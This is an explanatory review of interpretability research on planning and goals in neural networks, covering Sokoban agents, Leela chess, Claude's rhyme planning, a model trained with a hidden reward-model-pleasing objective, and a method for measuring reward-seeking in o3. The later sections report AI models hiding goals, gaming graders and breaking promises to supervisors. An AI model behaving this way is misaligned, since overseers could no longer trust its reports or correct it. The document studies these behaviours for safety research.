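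Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than editing all 11 channels did, so the researchers concluded that they had missed some of the circuits that track cheese. They found such circuits for only one of the network's two goals, reaching the cheese, which is an object in the picture and which the network's designers had meant it to seek. The network had learned its other goal, reaching the corner, without its designers intending it, and the researchers knew about that goal from watching the network move.

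### Plans for pushing boxes

Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI started with a more exact idea, proposing in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (2023) that a network that plans contains several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective. In a later interview with AXRP, Garriga-Alonso said that a researcher might not understand how the network represents or judges the future, but should be able to see a set of numbers from which the network picks the best. Deleting these numbers might stop the network from pursuing long-term goals. This idea of a planner is close to the economists' definition of an agent that maximises expected utility.

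Garriga-Alonso's group first trained a network on mazes, but these were too easy to be a good test of the idea. The network solved them by filling in dead ends until only the route to the goal was left, a method that works for little else. The group then moved to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. Because the player cannot pull boxes, one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

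The Sokoban networks in these studies share a DeepMind design with three layers that run three times before every move. They learn by trial and error and have no built-in model of the game. DeepMind's researchers suspected in 2019 that such a network plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has extra time to process the board before moving.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence actions. They also guessed which two concepts a Sokoban planner would use for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They trained probes to read these concepts from the network's activations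 at each square, and the probes did far better than ones that saw only the board.

When the researchers drew the probes' output as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive steps, several routes at a time grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. The probes could not have produced this pattern themselves, since each one reads a single square at a single moment. The search therefore revealed a method of planning that was not part of the researchers' initial, definite guess about the parts of a plan.

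The researchers also built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the player, or a box, along the long one. With edits to the last layer, the player took the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

### The missing evaluations

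Garriga-Alonso had expected to find numbers representing the value of each plan, but at first nobody found them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could read a box's movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but a probe for the plans' values failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

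They did see behaviour one would expect from a system with a goal. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level without pushing anything, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does this. When the researchers gave it extra processing time, the circling mostly disappeared. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan for finishing the level and followed that.

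A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand instead of using probes. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. They could not label 21 channels. Wiping the 59 channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference.

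With the channels labelled, the researchers could read part of the planning method from the weights. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers confirmed their understanding by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

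The researchers think the activations in these channels work rather like a value function, because targets spread positive values along the routes that lead to them and obstacles spread negative ones. But the values do not match the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because a long route gets no lower value than a short one. The network tends to take short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

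The earlier probe may have failed because it looked for one number per plan, while the network seems to spread its evaluation over the squares and use it to build the plan. Defining planning as "score the options, then pick the best" led people to look for plans but poorly described what they found. Garriga-Alonso had separate doubts by the time of the AXRP interview, because an AI system that hides its intentions might not compare possible futures at all. It would need only a short chain of reasoning to conclude that it should look well behaved for now.

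Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 results settle whether trained agents can be mesa-optimizers, AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The claim is fair for this network, on their definition. But the researchers knew the goal from the start, because training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets, and they could see both on the board.

### Looking ahead in chess

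Chess also gave researchers a good idea of what reasoning to look for in a network, because people know how to write chess programs by hand, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) remark in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move after a single pass through its layers, without the search program that normally accompanies it.

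The researchers wanted positions that no rule of thumb could solve, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept the roughly 22,500 that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. They numbered both players' moves, so Leela's current move is the first and its next is the third. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers guessed that it would store information about a future move in the activations for the squares involved in that move.

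To test this, they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth of Leela's 15 layers, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the effect of the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands because both were bound to matter. The most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

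They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing a single attention weight in this head, out of roughly 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5. Nobody had predicted this head. It stood out when the researchers tested all the heads one at a time, and one of them then noticed which squares it attended to. A probe modelled on the head predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

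Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that call for looking ahead, and they did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override Leela's look-ahead. A researcher who finds a plan inside a network therefore cannot assume the network will follow it.

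### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2023 Garriga-Alonso avoided language models because it seemed hard to probe for their goals, "whatever they are". Researchers at Anthropic later found a plan in one while trying to show that it does not plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They had guessed that the model improvises until the end of the second line and then picks a word that rhymes.

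Researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace which features affected a model's output as it wrote a rhyming poem. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

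This is good evidence that researchers can find a plan when they expect the opposite. They succeeded partly because the planned word was an ordinary English word, which made the features that stood for it easy to label. They also had the idea of planning in mind, since they had set out to disprove it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since used much simpler methods to steer many other language models' rhymes and answers to questions.

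### A hidden objective that researchers planted

Anthropic also looked for a goal that lasts longer than a plan to rhyme one line of verse. It studied a version of Claude that its researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The researchers had given the model invented documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and it learned to behave accordingly. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly.

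Four teams then audited the model. They knew they were looking for something worrying, but not what it was or how the model had acquired it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

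The audit is the closest researchers have come to a blind test for goals. Using sparse autoencoders, the auditors found features for pleasing biased reward models, though nobody had told them to look for such features. But the test was easier than a real search in two ways. The auditors knew there was something to find, so they had a reason to keep going when a model looked normal. The people who planted the objective had also described the biases in plain English in the training data, where a good search could find them. Nobody will have written a description of a goal that arises by accident during training.

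### Where the goals came from

In each of these cases, researchers could learn what the system was aiming at from somewhere other than its activations.

| Network | Internal state that researchers found | Source of the aim | How long the state is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Error in predicting reward | The prompt | One game |
| Maze solver | Position of the cheese | The training reward | One maze |
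| Sokoban player | Routes for boxes and player | The training reward | One level |
| Leela | A later move in the best line | Training to play chess well | One position |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A word to end the line | The first line of the poem | One line |
| Claude with a hidden goal | Pleasing biased reward models | The researchers who trained it | Many conversations |

Most of the states in the table are targets or plans rather than goals in a broader sense. The Sokoban network's routes describe how it will finish the current level, but nobody has found a separate state that represents the goal of finishing levels and would still be there if the boxes were gone. There may be no such state, because weights that extend routes from boxes and targets are enough to make the network finish levels. The network may be the kind of system Rajcic and Søgaard had in mind, which reaches a goal without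 representing it.

Ordinary notions of a target and a plan have worked well so far and have been easy to correct, but in these cases a person could look at the board, the poem or the training data and see what the network's goal might be. None of these studies found a general, lasting goal that nobody had specified beforehand. The maze network's preference for the corner comes closest to a goal that nobody intended, but it is narrow and the evidence for it is behavioural.

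### A tendency to please the grader

Large language models may be developing a broader goal that their developers do not intend. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its developers want. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), presents a way to distinguish them without finding either aim inside the model.

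The researchers change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes. They do this by training the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on that information. They do not put the new belief in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

In early trials this gave misleading results. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt the style because it inferred that users like it too. So the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one, the grader *G* prefers a feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, and a rival authority *D* prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. If *R* is how often a copy's code has the feature, the measure is

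$$R(G\text{ prefers }f,\ D\text{ does not})-R(D\text{ prefers }f,\ G\text{ does not})$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the rival scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. The researchers use log-odds instead of plain rates in most comparisons, because plain rates can hide an effect when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every case. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training had not fully overcome this.

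They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete the work only by breaking the promise.

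| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late model therefore kept its promises mostly when it believed the grader rewarded this, and broke them mostly when it believed only its developers wanted them kept.

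This is better evidence of a general aim than any of the plans, because the same tendency appears in quotation marks and in broken promises. Nobody trained o3 to please graders as such. But researchers had the concept first. People had been writing for years before this experiment about models that might seek reward, and Højmark and colleagues needed the idea of a grader to write their documents.

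Some evidence also comes from Anthropic's study of the internals of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite. Using probes, Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model therefore uses this representation, but that does not show that the grader's approval is its goal, since a conscientious student would also do worse in an exam after forgetting that there is an examiner.

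Højmark and colleagues do not try to settle that question. Their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. In the second case, the method would detect the strategy but miss the goal behind it. It also compares only the authorities the researchers thought to include. They acknowledge that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

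A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the invented documents describe graders, users and developers in human terms and the method depends on the model having roughly matching concepts. Højmark and colleagues expect larger models to have clearer concepts of these roles, but they also suggest that heavy reinforcement learning could change a model's concepts until ordinary documents no longer describe them well. Such a model might seek reward and still not respond to the documents' claims about the grader.
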